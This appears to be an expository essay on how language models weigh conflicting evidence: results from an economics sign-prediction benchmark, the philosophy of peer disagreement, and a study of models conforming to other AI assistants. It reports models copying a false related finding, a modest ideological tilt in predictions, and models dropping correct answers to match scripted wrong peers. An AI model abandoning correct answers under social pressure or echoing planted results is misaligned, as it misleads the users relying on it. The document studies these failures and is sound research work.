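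One example is whether government spending raises national output. The related study uses American data from 1955 to 2014 to estimate the effect under two combinations of monetary and fiscal policy, and reports a positive effect. The target study combines household evidence on stimulus cheques with national data on spending that professional forecasters had not expected, mostly from 1981 to 2008. Its description mentions deficit financing and "monetary accommodation", meaning the central bank does not raise interest rates enough to cancel out the spending.

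GPT-5.2 answered that the effect in the target study is positive. It compared the two settings in its explanation but relied mainly on what economists generally find under such conditions. It had given the same answer, for much the same reasons, when it was not given the related study.

Lee and colleagues then changed the related study's result to negative. GPT-5.2 still answered that the target effect is positive. It suggested that the negative result came from a regime in which monetary policy offsets the spending. This explanation is good economics, but the researchers had made up the negative result.

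### With and without the related study

The central comparison asks each of 19 models about the same target studies with and without the related study. The table gives average accuracy.

| Pairs | Without the related study | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign (291) | 83.3% | 87.7% | +4.4 |
| Different signs (124) | 55.8% | 44.3% | −11.5 |
| All (415) | 75.1% | 74.8% | −0.3 |

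Given the related study, the average model gets about 13 more answers right where the finding carries over and about 14 more wrong where it doesn't. These changes almost cancel, so the bottom row alone would make it look as if models ignore the study.

The 2025 version of the benchmark made the problem look larger. It reported that the commercial models' accuracy was 32.6 points lower on pairs with different signs than on all pairs, but that drop includes difficulty the questions had even without the related study. In the revised results, the gap between same-sign and different-sign pairs is 43.4 points with the related study and 27.5 points without it. Over-transfer can therefore account for at most 15.9 points of the gap.

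A longer prompt might lower accuracy by itself, so Lee and colleagues also ran a control with an unrelated study. In a sharper check, they showed the models the three possible false signs for each pair in turn and kept the rest of the prompt the same. In 48.8% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once across the three versions. The answers matched the displayed sign 32.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% when the researchers shuffled the displayed signs among the answers, so the reported result shifts some answers towards it.

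With false signs, average accuracy was 58.7%, about 16 points lower than with no related study. This drop is less clearly a fault, because the prompt presents the false result as a finding from another study, and a model that hasn't learned the literature has no particular basis for rejecting it. Three economists who took a small version of the same test got only 7 of 30 answers right. Always copying the false sign would score about 10%, because in some pairs the false sign matches the target's.

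### When copying is reasonable

A model that always repeated the sign of the related study's finding would be right on 291 of 415 pairs, or 70.1%. Five of the 19 models, including GPT-4o, scored lower than that. Some reliance on the related study is clearly sensible.

The averages give a rough answer. Consider the cases where a model's unaided answer conflicts with the related study. On same-sign pairs, every such conflict is one where the study is right and the model wrong:

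(1 − 0.833) × 291 ≈ 49 pairs

On different-sign pairs, the model is right and the study misleading in

0.558 × 124 ≈ 69 pairs

In the remaining conflicts neither is right. When the average model disagrees with the precedent, its own answer is therefore slightly more likely to be right, but ignoring the precedent would miss 49 possible corrections. A model that followed the precedent whenever the finding carried over, and otherwise kept its own answer, would get all 291 same-sign pairs and 69 of the others right, or 87%. Knowing when a finding carries over would thus raise the average model's accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, from 75%.

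The models differ enormously in how close they come to this. The same-sign column below follows from the other two.

| Model | Same sign | Different signs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copying | 100% | 0% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.8% | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 66.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | 47.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 39.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.9% | 13.7% | 72.0% |

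Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 have nearly the same overall score, but Opus is a much better choice for questions about unusual settings. Qwen3 8B comes close to pure copying. The prompt warned the models that signs could differ between contexts, which hinted that copying might fail.

Newer models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results already show that language models need not over-transfer this much.

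The only human comparison comes from economists, who each answered ten questions from the ordinary version. They got 70.0% right overall, about the same as the commercial models on those questions (68.9%). Where the signs differed, the economists got 47.2% right, compared with 36.3% for the commercial models and 22.6% for the open ones. This gap is consistent with economists thinking harder about context, but the 47.2% is based on a handful of answers. Still, the result suggests that 100% is not a realistic expectation on these questions.

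### Whether the best model remembers the answers

Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may come from having memorized papers. It correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9% of 68 papers in the benchmark when given only the description, treatment and outcome.

The evidence that memory drives the scores is weak, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 47.1% of the papers and Claude Opus 4.6 only 26.5%, yet Opus did better on pairs with different signs (66.1% against 58.1%). On the 68 questions in the recall test, which were asked without a related study, naming the paper had almost no correlation with getting the sign right for any model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models were also no more accurate on heavily cited papers once Lee and colleagues controlled for the year, the journal and the sign, whereas GPT-5's answers about Cochrane reviews were much better for reviews with many citations.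 These findings don't rule memory out, because a model can remember a result without being able to name the paper.

### Effects that are missing or uncertain

Models rarely predict that a study found no effect. When the correct answer was "none", they gave it 19% of the time on average across four tests. The rate was 18.1% for economics and 10.0% for finance without a related study, and about 24% with one, whether the related study's sign was true or false. When the correct answer was a positive effect and there was no related study, they were right about 80% of the time.

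Part of this is because the task is to give the most likely sign. If a model assigns an effect a 60% chance of being positive and a 25% chance of being insignificant, "positive" is the right answer, and a model that chooses answers this way will almost never choose "none".

The label is also ambiguous, because a study can miss a real effect if it is too small. Suppose the true effect is exactly twice the standard error in two different places. Each study then has about a 52% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that one does and the other doesn't is

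2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50

Half of all such pairs would count as having different signs even though nothing differs between the settings. The 124 pairs therefore include true reversals as well as disagreements such as positive against none, some of which may be due to chance. The benchmark records only signs, so a moderator analysis can't separate the two.

In another test, the researchers removed the description of the setting and added "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o chose it for only 6.8% of economics questions and 9.4% of finance questions. For the rest, it predicted what a study found without knowing where or when the study took place. This result is harder to excuse, although GPT-4o is an old model and a good guess at the usual sign still has some value when the setting is missing.

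### Plausible or portable

A finding that fits what people generally expect may not hold in a particular setting. For example, an economist may find it plausible that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but this may not be true in a town where one employer dominates the labour market. EconCausal is meant to test whether models can judge what holds in a given setting, but a model can answer many of its questions correctly by choosing the expected effect, because that is what most studies find. GPT-5.2's answers about government spending would have been the same for nearly any rich country with an accommodating central bank.

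The benchmark doesn't record which feature of the setting makes a sign change, so it cannot fully separate the two. A model could answer correctly on a pair with different signs by spotting the deciding feature, by remembering the paper, or by relying on a general expectation that happened to be right. The short descriptions may also omit the deciding feature. When Lee and colleagues raised the descriptions' limit from 100 to 300 words, average accuracy rose by only 0.66 percentage points, and changes for individual models ranged from −7.7 to +10.8 points. Giving models more reasoning effort also had mixed effects. Perhaps the longer descriptions omit the feature too, or perhaps the models read it but don't use it, which would be a recognition–use gap.

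A matched comparison could show whether a model judges if a finding applies to a new setting or just relies on the usual finding. The researchers could change one phrase in the government spending example so that the central bank raises interest rates sharply in response. A model that considers the setting should become less confident that the effect is positive, while the confidence of one that relies on the usual finding would not change. The comparison would not require knowing the true answer for the new setting.

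Models' expectations about what is plausible may also lean politically. A companion paper, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), identifies 1,056 of the same 10,490 findings where a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would expect different signs. For 878 of these, the published result matches one side's expectation. Twenty models predicted the sign correctly 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist view and 59.8% when it matched the market view. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20.2 percentage points, and almost absent in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards the market view.

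That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The interventionist side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases. Someone with no political bias who guessed the interventionist side at random 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist results and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of 15.4 points. Of the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5% had the interventionist sign, only slightly more than its true share.

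The direction of the errors is better evidence. More of the correct answers were interventionist, so the models had more chances to err towards the market, yet their errors leaned towards intervention by 2.3 percentage points in commercial models and 7.3 in open ones. This suggests a modest tilt, and adding a worked example to the prompt did not eliminate it. The tilt matters for conflicting studies because a model already inclined towards one result may be less likely to identify the settings where each result holds.

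### What economists know about generalising

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers, and found that effects varied a great deal between studies of the same kind of programme. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. Accounting for such characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. A ministry that reads only about charities' pilot schemes should therefore expect smaller effects from its own version, and an assistant advising the ministry should point this out.

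Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) argue in *Context Matters for Size* that in important cases the moderator is a feature of a whole economy or its institutions rather than of the people in the study. If so, splitting one study's participants by age or income can't reveal it, because they all live under the same institutions. Pritchett and Sandefur warn against copying medical reviews that give most of the weight to the most rigorous studies and make no allowance for context.

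Their alternative is to give more credit to weaker evidence from the right place. As with pooling or splitting the reading studies, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. Suppose a randomised trial abroad has a standard error of 0.05, but the true effect there differs by 0.30 from the effect at home. A local study without randomisation has a standard error of 0.10 and a bias of 0.15, because the people who joined the programme were keener to begin with. For the effect at home, the errors are

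trial abroad: 0.30² + 0.05² = 0.0925

local study: 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325

The local study without an experiment is much more accurate than the trial from a different setting, although a trial in a similar country would be more accurate still. Pritchett and Sandefur's *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* made this comparison with real estimates for microcredit, migration and education, and found that local evidence without an experiment did better than experiments from elsewhere. The comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody knows in advance how biased the local study is or how much the countries differ. Still, this is a reason to be wary of a model that follows the most rigorous-looking study regardless of where it took place.

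EconCausal gives only one precedent per question, which leaves out most of this problem. A single earlier study can't show whether effects vary, or what they vary with. Someone weighing real evidence would have several studies that disagree, and could check whether those from places like the target agree with each other. A closer test would give models four studies from one kind of setting and two from another, then ask about a new place that resembles the settings of the two. Unlike a test with a single precedent, this would separate the answer favoured by most of the studies from the answer favoured by the most relevant ones.

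Newer models seem to know a good deal about what works where. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size and direction of each effect. The results first became public after the models' training data ended, which largely rules out recalling them from training, and the models had no web access. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers.

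That average is a weak baseline because the other papers cover unrelated programmes. A pooled estimate from earlier studies of the same programme would be a stronger one. In Vivalt's 2020 data, such estimates differed from the next study's result by a median of 0.093, but that figure is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's error because the studies and effects were different. Small errors are also easier to achieve when most effects are close to zero. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was only about half that of forecasting zero for every study (0.021 against 0.040).

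The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. When asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, five of the six models gave ranges that did so 75 to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans, which might mean that detail about the setting helps, or only that well-documented studies are easier to predict. The forecasts show that a current model can judge a described setting on its merits. Vivalt did not test whether the same model would still do so if its context also included a striking result from another setting.

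## What philosophers say a disagreement between equals requires

Differences in date, track record or study location often explain why sources disagree. Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements that no such difference explains, where two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, yet reach different answers. Philosophers call these people *epistemic peers* on that question, and argue about how much each should change their answer after hearing the other's.

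### Two answers to one bill

The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, call them Mira and Tom, calculate each share in their heads. Mira gets $43 and Tom gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more than usual, and both feel as sure as they normally do.

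Suppose each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never coincide. They then disagree unless both are right:

P(they disagree) = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

P($43 is right, given that they disagree) = (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

P(neither is right, given that they disagree) = (0.1 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

Mira's confidence in $43 should fall from 90% to 47%, and she should be equally confident in $45. Christensen also concludes, without assigning numbers, that the two answers now deserve roughly equal confidence.

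*Conciliationism* is the view that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move significantly towards the peer's opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a strict form, the *equal weight view*, on which Mira should think Tom exactly as likely to be right as she is. Richard Feldman argued in 2006 that people should suspend judgement on any belief that a peer disputes. Lougheed (2019) calls this conclusion highly sceptical in *Disagreement and Change of View*.

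The best argument for equal weight is Elga's. Two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After 20 disagreements, that friend could be about 95% confident of having been right in most of them, and so have grounds for claiming to be the better judge. But comparing two lists of answers without knowing the results can't provide those grounds. Any figure above 50% leads to the same absurd conclusion if the series is long enough.

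### Why the one who is right might hold firm

Thomas Kelly defended the opposite view in 2005, arguing that the situation is not symmetrical because one of the two may have reasoned correctly. If the shares do come to $43, the numbers on the bill support Mira's answer, and Tom's slip gives nobody a good reason to believe $45. Mira may therefore keep her belief, and Tom should change his. Elga calls this the right-reasons view, to distinguish it from the view that people may favour their own opinions simply because they hold them. Both are *steadfast* views.

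Kelly supported his view with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that divides philosophers over whether to take one box or two. He imagined a world with the same arguments as ours, but where everybody happens to favour taking one box. He thought a student there has no better grounds for confidence than a student in a divided world, because the worlds differ only in how many people hold each view. Both students can see that intelligent people could disagree about the problem.

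Christensen replies that an actual disagreement is evidence of an actual mistake, whereas a possible one only reminds people that they are fallible. The restaurant figures bear this out. Before Mira hears Tom's answer, her 90% already allows for the chance that he will disagree. If he agrees, she can be certain, since wrong answers never coincide. If he disagrees, she drops to 47%. Weighted by how likely each is, these average back to where she started:

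0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.47 ≈ 0.90

Two of Christensen's other examples seem to refute the claim that someone who reasons correctly is entitled to stay fully confident. In the first, Mira is dining with 17 superb mental calculators who all get $45. It would be grossly irrational for her to stay as sure of $43 as before, even if she happened to be right. In the second, a doctor works out a patient's dose, then learns that she had earlier been given a drug that makes 99% of people botch such calculations. She ought to have the dose checked even if she is one of the 1% the drug doesn't affect, because she can't tell that she is.

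### The total evidence view

Kelly later gave disagreement more weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011, first published in 2010) considers two people who share a substantial body of evidence. One is 80% confident in a hypothesis and the other is 20% confident, which is the right response to the evidence. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the original evidence no longer affects how confident they should be.

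On the *total evidence view*, what the two should believe depends on both the original evidence and how each of them reacted to it. The person at 20% should probably become a little more confident, while the person at 80% should become much less confident. Since they now share all their evidence, they should end up at about the same level of confidence, perhaps 30%.

In another of Kelly's examples, both people misread the evidence. It supports 30% confidence in a claim, but they start at 70% and 90% and compromise at 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that splitting the difference between two mistaken opinions could make 80% the reasonable one. A conciliationist might answer that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient, because the two people also had to read the evidence properly. But then the two people in the first example would end up with the same evidence and the same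 50% confidence, and only one of them would be reasonable, which is a problem for that answer.

The total evidence view can also handle the 17 calculators, because Kelly holds that the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence almost entirely. But the view is harder to use, because it has no formula for how much each part counts and the person at 80% doesn't know who misread the evidence. Both people could move a little, each thinking the other should move more. Any rule about following the evidence has this problem to some extent, since people who misjudge evidence rarely notice. Still, the problem suggests that the total evidence view better describes what the evidence supports, while equal weight is the better policy for someone who can't tell which of the two made the mistake.

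Philosophers also dispute whether both opinions could be reasonable. If 70% and 69% are both reasonable levels of confidence, and both people know this, Kelly sees no reason for either to change. He concludes that equal weight requires the *uniqueness thesis*, that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Christensen disagrees. In his example, two doctors weigh the same symptoms differently, and each gives 65% to the diagnosis that the other gives 35%. It would be wrong for one of them to order an excruciating treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion has just as much support. Strict uniqueness is hard to believe, but a 30-point gap, unlike a one-point gap, is good evidence that at least one doctor has gone wrong.

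### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Conciliationism works only if Mira can't argue that the answer is $43 and so Tom must be wrong. Christensen rules this argument out with an *independence* requirement, under which Mira should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

This appears to go wrong if Tom announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Mira can surely ignore him, but her reason, that $450 is impossible, seems to be part of the reasoning in dispute. Christensen replies that her confidence now comes from checking a share against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that Tom evidently skipped this check. This reason concerns only the two methods, so it would count against Mira in the same way if she had said $450.

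Elga's more general answer is that Mira should be as confident that she is right as she would have been beforehand that she would be right in circumstances like these. Before dinner, she would have expected Tom to be at fault in any dispute where his answer seemed insane to her. If Tom found her answer just as insane, and each of them had been right about equally often in past disputes of that sort, she should again consider them equally likely to be right.

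Being very sure is not enough on its own, as Christensen's lottery example shows. A friend holds one ticket in a million. To check it, each of them adds three long numbers printed on the ticket and compares the total with the winning number. He finds no match, and she announces that she has won. Suppose each adds correctly 90% of the time and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. The ticket had one chance in a million of winning, but her slip had only about one chance in a million of producing the winning number, so the two cancel. The chance that she has won is

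(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47

His confidence that she has lost should drop from 99.9999% to 53%.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) gives a harder example. Rory mentions the Black Death to Max, a colleague who normally knows as much history as she does, and Max says it never happened. Rory plainly shouldn't become unsure about the plague, but her best reason for dismissing Max is her evidence that it did happen. One reply, which Justin credits to Christensen, is that Max's claim is so strange that he is more likely to be joking or to have lost a bet than to be honestly mistaken.

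Justin prefers to narrow the requirement so that Rory has to set aside only the common knowledge on which she and Max are peers. She may still rely on a magazine article she has read about the plague. He admits this reply could fail if Max had read the article too. The first reply seems better because it works no matter what Max has read.

### Conciliating without averaging

Mira should not conclude that the shares are $44. Neither calculation supports that figure, and it shares the leftover 5% of confidence with every other remaining answer. Conciliating means moving confidence from one answer to another, not averaging the answers. Averaging makes more sense in Kelly's example of two thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, because the true temperature may well lie between the readings.

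Averaging two people's levels of confidence can also mislead. Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely to begin with, and two forecasters with separate evidence each put the chance of rain at 80%. Each forecast multiplies the odds by 4, in the same way as a report from a witness with a known track record:

combined odds = (first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds) / starting odds = (4 × 4) / 1 = 16

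Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. Averaging gives 80%, as if the second forecaster had added nothing.

| The two forecasts | Average | Combined as separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% and 70% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% and 40% | 65% | 86% |

The methods agree in the top row, and people may confuse them because most of the philosophers' examples are symmetrical in this way. The figure of 94% also depends on the forecasters having separate evidence. If they read the same data in the same way, the second forecast adds nothing and 80% is correct. The figure depends on the starting odds too. Where it rains on four days in five anyway, both forecasters are only reporting the usual rate, and the combined odds are (4 × 4) / 4 = 4, or 80%.

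Despite the name, Elga does not take equal weight to mean averaging in general. One reason is that two people can be peers on arithmetic without being peers on euthanasia. Justin describes a resulting technical problem that David Jehle and Branden Fitelson found. Suppose an editor assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to four mutually exclusive possibilities. A colleague who is a peer on only the first two assigns those 0.2 and 0.2. If the editor averages the first two and leaves the others alone, the results are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.9. The editor then has to adjust the other two, and averaging doesn't determine how.

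### Someone who hears both sides

Part of the case for steadfastness depends on being a party to the dispute. David Enoch, whose argument Justin examines, holds that people can't help starting from their own beliefs. Mira therefore compares what she sees as the fact that the share is $43 with Tom's mere belief that it is $45, and she may put more of the blame on Tom. Christensen answers that if two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, it makes no difference which one a person is wearing.

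Another diner, Priya, hasn't done the sum, so she has no answer of her own to favour. If she hears only "$43" and "$45", she should treat them equally. Kelly agrees that peers' opinions deserve equal weight when they are all the evidence one has. The right-reasons view doesn't help her, because she doesn't know who reasoned correctly.

But Priya can do better than weigh the speakers, because she can look at the bill. Suppose it comes to $180 before the tip, and Tom's scribbled figures show that he added 25%:

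agreed tip: 180 × 1.20 / 5 = $43.20

Tom's tip: 180 × 1.25 / 5 = $45

This explains both answers. A language model reading two conflicting documents on a subject it knows nothing about is in Priya's position, and a model that has already given an answer is in Mira's.

### How equal peers have to be

Under some definitions, peers must share all their evidence and be equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, doubts that such people are easy to find, and if there were none, conciliationism would never apply.

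In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) consider that definition too strict because it describes clones. Under their looser definition, peers need only be in equally good positions to judge the question. Researchers at two leading institutes that study apes, one in Germany and one in Japan, set up and interpret their experiments very differently, but they could still be peers on how great apes use gestures. European research funders also treat experts as peers in practice when they average a panel's scores for a grant proposal.

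Conciliation doesn't actually require exact equality. If Tom were right only 80% of the time and Mira 90%, a disagreement would lower her confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.28 ≈ 0.64

with 29% for Tom's answer. She should still favour her own, but with far less than 90% confidence. As Christensen points out, even a somewhat less reliable person's disagreement is worth taking into account.

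### When a difference between speakers counts

Tom used a 25% tip, so he worked out a different quantity from the one the table had agreed on. That disqualifies his answer, but it doesn't make him worse at calculating than Mira. Some scientific disputes are similar. Cocchiaro and Trpin mention one about Covid vaccines, in which some researchers measured how well the vaccine protects a person and another considered whether vaccinated people expose themselves to more risk. Both sides can be right, and nobody needs to decide who is the better scientist.

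Other differences make a speaker less reliable on the question at hand. In one of Elga's examples, a friend can't think straight in hot weather. Suppose Mira knew this about Tom and expected in advance to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disputes. If the evening turns out hot, she should be 80% confident that she is right. This confidence is justified because she learned how heat affects Tom independently of tonight's disagreement and would have applied that knowledge whatever answers they reached. She must also be willing to trust her own answer less if she is the one whose thinking suffers in the heat.

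Citing a difference between the two sides is special pleading when the only evidence that it matters is the disagreement itself. Christensen quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who concedes that his political opponents have all his evidence and judge it just as well. Van Inwagen then supposes that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack, but they could suppose the same about themselves.

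Citing a real difference can also be special pleading if someone looks for it only after the disagreement arises. Mira might notice that Tom sat further from the bill, slept badly, took longer, started later or dislikes maths. If none of these differences affects accuracy and each independently has an even chance of favouring her, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Analysts who search for a moderator after seeing the results run the same risk.

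Enoch would let Mira lower her estimates of both her own reliability and Tom's, but Tom's more sharply. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once as a reason to doubt the answer and again as a reason to demote Tom. The objection is too strong, because one event can be evidence about both the answer and Tom's reliability. Suppose Mira and Tom had each been right in 90 of 100 past cases. Counting tonight's dispute as 0.47 of a success for each gives both 90.47 out of 101, or 89.6%. But Enoch has no reason for Tom's figure to fall further than Mira's. Cocchiaro and Trpin point out that if disagreement alone could demote people, a mathematics undergraduate could dismiss two Fields medallists.

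Moral and political disputes are harder. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Even setting aside her reasoning on abortion itself, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't consider her a peer. This is how Elga avoids the conclusion that people must suspend judgement on everything their intelligent friends dispute.

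It is not clear that Ann is entitled to rank Beth lower. The errors she attributes to Beth are earlier disagreements that nobody has settled, like the horse races with no official results. It would be different if Beth had made predictions that both of them could see had failed. A defender could reply that without the connected questions, Ann would have almost nothing by which to judge Beth. That might justify not calling Beth an equal, but it does not justify ranking her lower. Christensen accepts the sceptical result for much of philosophy. He thinks disagreement is common where evidence is thin or people handle it badly, so we should be less confident about such subjects.

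### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Conciliationism is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson notes of the equal weight view, and apparent peers disagree about it. Jonathan Dixon argued in 2024 that its supporters must therefore suspend belief in it, and that peers will also dispute any premise they add to escape this. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be."

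Justin replies that the argument assumes people either believe a view or suspend judgement. If they instead hold it with some degree of confidence, conciliating need not leave them at 50%. If eight peers are 80% confident in conciliationism and two are 10% confident, the average is 66%, which may be enough for belief. But the result depends on what philosophers think of conciliationism, and he says himself that its reception has been largely negative.

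A better reply is that Dixon's argument shows at most that nobody should be confident of conciliationism, not that it is false. Mira doesn't need the general theory to doubt $43, because her and Tom's equal records are reason enough. The rest of Justin's defence is also conditional. He argues that if evidence about one's own reliability should change one's beliefs about the world at all, conciliationism probably follows, but he leaves open whether it should.

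### What works for a group

A policy that suits one person may not suit a group of researchers. In a simulation Igor Douven published in 2010, steadfast groups got fairly close to the truth quickly, while conciliatory groups took longer but ended up closer. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, presents a model that separates what scientists believe from what they choose to test.

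In one simulation, scientists compare two theories whose tests succeed 50.1% and 50.0% of the time. In each of 10,000 rounds, every scientist runs 1,000 tests of one theory and shares the results with everyone. Steadfast scientists learn from all the data but ignore each other's opinions. Conciliatory scientists also learn from all the data, but in one version they average their opinions, and in another they become easier to sway when they disagree.

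If the scientists test only the theory they currently think better, steadfast groups settle on the right one significantly more often than conciliatory groups. Conciliatory scientists agree after every round, so they all test the same theory. A run of misleading results can turn them all against the better theory, and they then stop collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

Steadfast groups lose their advantage when each scientist has a 0.5% chance per round of testing the other theory. They regain it if scientists never explore this way and switch only after the other theory has looked better for ten rounds. With a wait of 50 rounds, ten-member groups succeed 95.7% of the time if steadfast and 93.1% if conciliatory. The model is very simple, and even its steadfast scientists accept everyone's data, so it doesn't justify ignoring a rival's evidence.

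Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists face two conflicting demands, and that holding firm is easier to justify when new evidence is on the way. They apply this to two epidemiologists, Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson, who argued publicly in 2020 about how deadly Covid was. The two men's firmness may have helped others by keeping different lines of research and two public health strategies going. However, much of that benefit comes from what people investigate rather than how confident they are. A scientist whose confidence in a theory drops to 50% after a peer objects can still go on testing it.

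## A model's own answer against its peers and its documents

A language model that has already answered a question may have to weigh its answer against one from another model, a document or the user.

### Four assistants who disagree

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model first answered every question alone. It then got the question again, with a note listing scripted answers attributed to other AI assistants, and had to reply immediately. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice on 57 school and professional subjects), GPQA (hard multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without options).

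The table shows how often a model switched to its peers' wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly alone.

| The peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four, all wrong and "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four, all wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

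When four peers gave the same wrong answer and a model abandoned its right one, it switched to the peers' answer 84 to 89% of the time.

Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one lowered the rate by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer hardly helped. So having a peer who agrees with the model seems to matter more than breaking the unanimity.

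On every test, peers who claimed certainty persuaded at least 21 of the 23 models less often than peers who simply gave the answer. Adding a reason raised conformity on MMLU by only 2.1 points, and 9 of the 23 models did not conform more because of it. The reason was a sentence claiming that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which has no bearing on the question. Hussain and Nielbo therefore go too far in saying that the models treat a stated reason as evidence.

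When four peers answered wrongly, Yi-1.5 34B switched on 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 83.7%. Conformity was almost uncorrelated with a model's active parameters (0.01), but more accurate models conformed less (−0.64). Across the 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Conformity also varied by test, and Yi switched on 63% of its correct SimpleQA answers. Models conformed most when they had the least to check an answer against. On SimpleQA, for instance, they conformed on 77.5% of questions about a number and 59.8% of those about a person.

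Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. A model that can answer a share k of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k) / 4. The average GPQA score of 36.9% then implies that k is about 16% and that 57% of the right answers were guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the count using only right answers that the model had kept against a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, even though this filter removed the answers easiest to overturn.

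### Whether the models should have held firm

A conciliationist could reply that switching is often the right response. All the peers in the table's "all wrong" rows were wrong because the researchers wrote them that way, and the models had no means of knowing this. Suppose that the model and its four peers are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and spread those errors evenly over the three wrong options. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. With four votes against one, the odds that the peers are right are

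7⁴ / 7 = 343 to 1

Under these assumptions, an ideal reasoner would switch every time and score 100% for conformity. If the four assistants were instead copies that always make the same mistakes, they would count as one vote and the odds would be even. The prompt didn't specify how accurate the peers were or whether their errors were independent, so we can't judge how badly a model reasons from its conformity rate alone.

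Hussain and Nielbo's better idea was to run the reverse case as well. They define two rates:

- *Resistance*: the share of its right answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one.
- *Receptivity*: the share of its wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one.

They then tried six remedies. Four come from earlier research on conformity, and two are their own (Anchored Reconsideration and reasoning first). These are the results on MMLU.

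| Remedy | What changes in the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a third answer | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Question Distillation | "Focus only on the question itself" | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Empowered Persona | The model is told it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
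| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

Reflection gained 7.9 points of resistance and lost 15.3 of receptivity. The other quick-answer remedies made the same kind of exchange, and a straight line fits the first six rows well:

resistance ≈ 104 − 0.48 × receptivity

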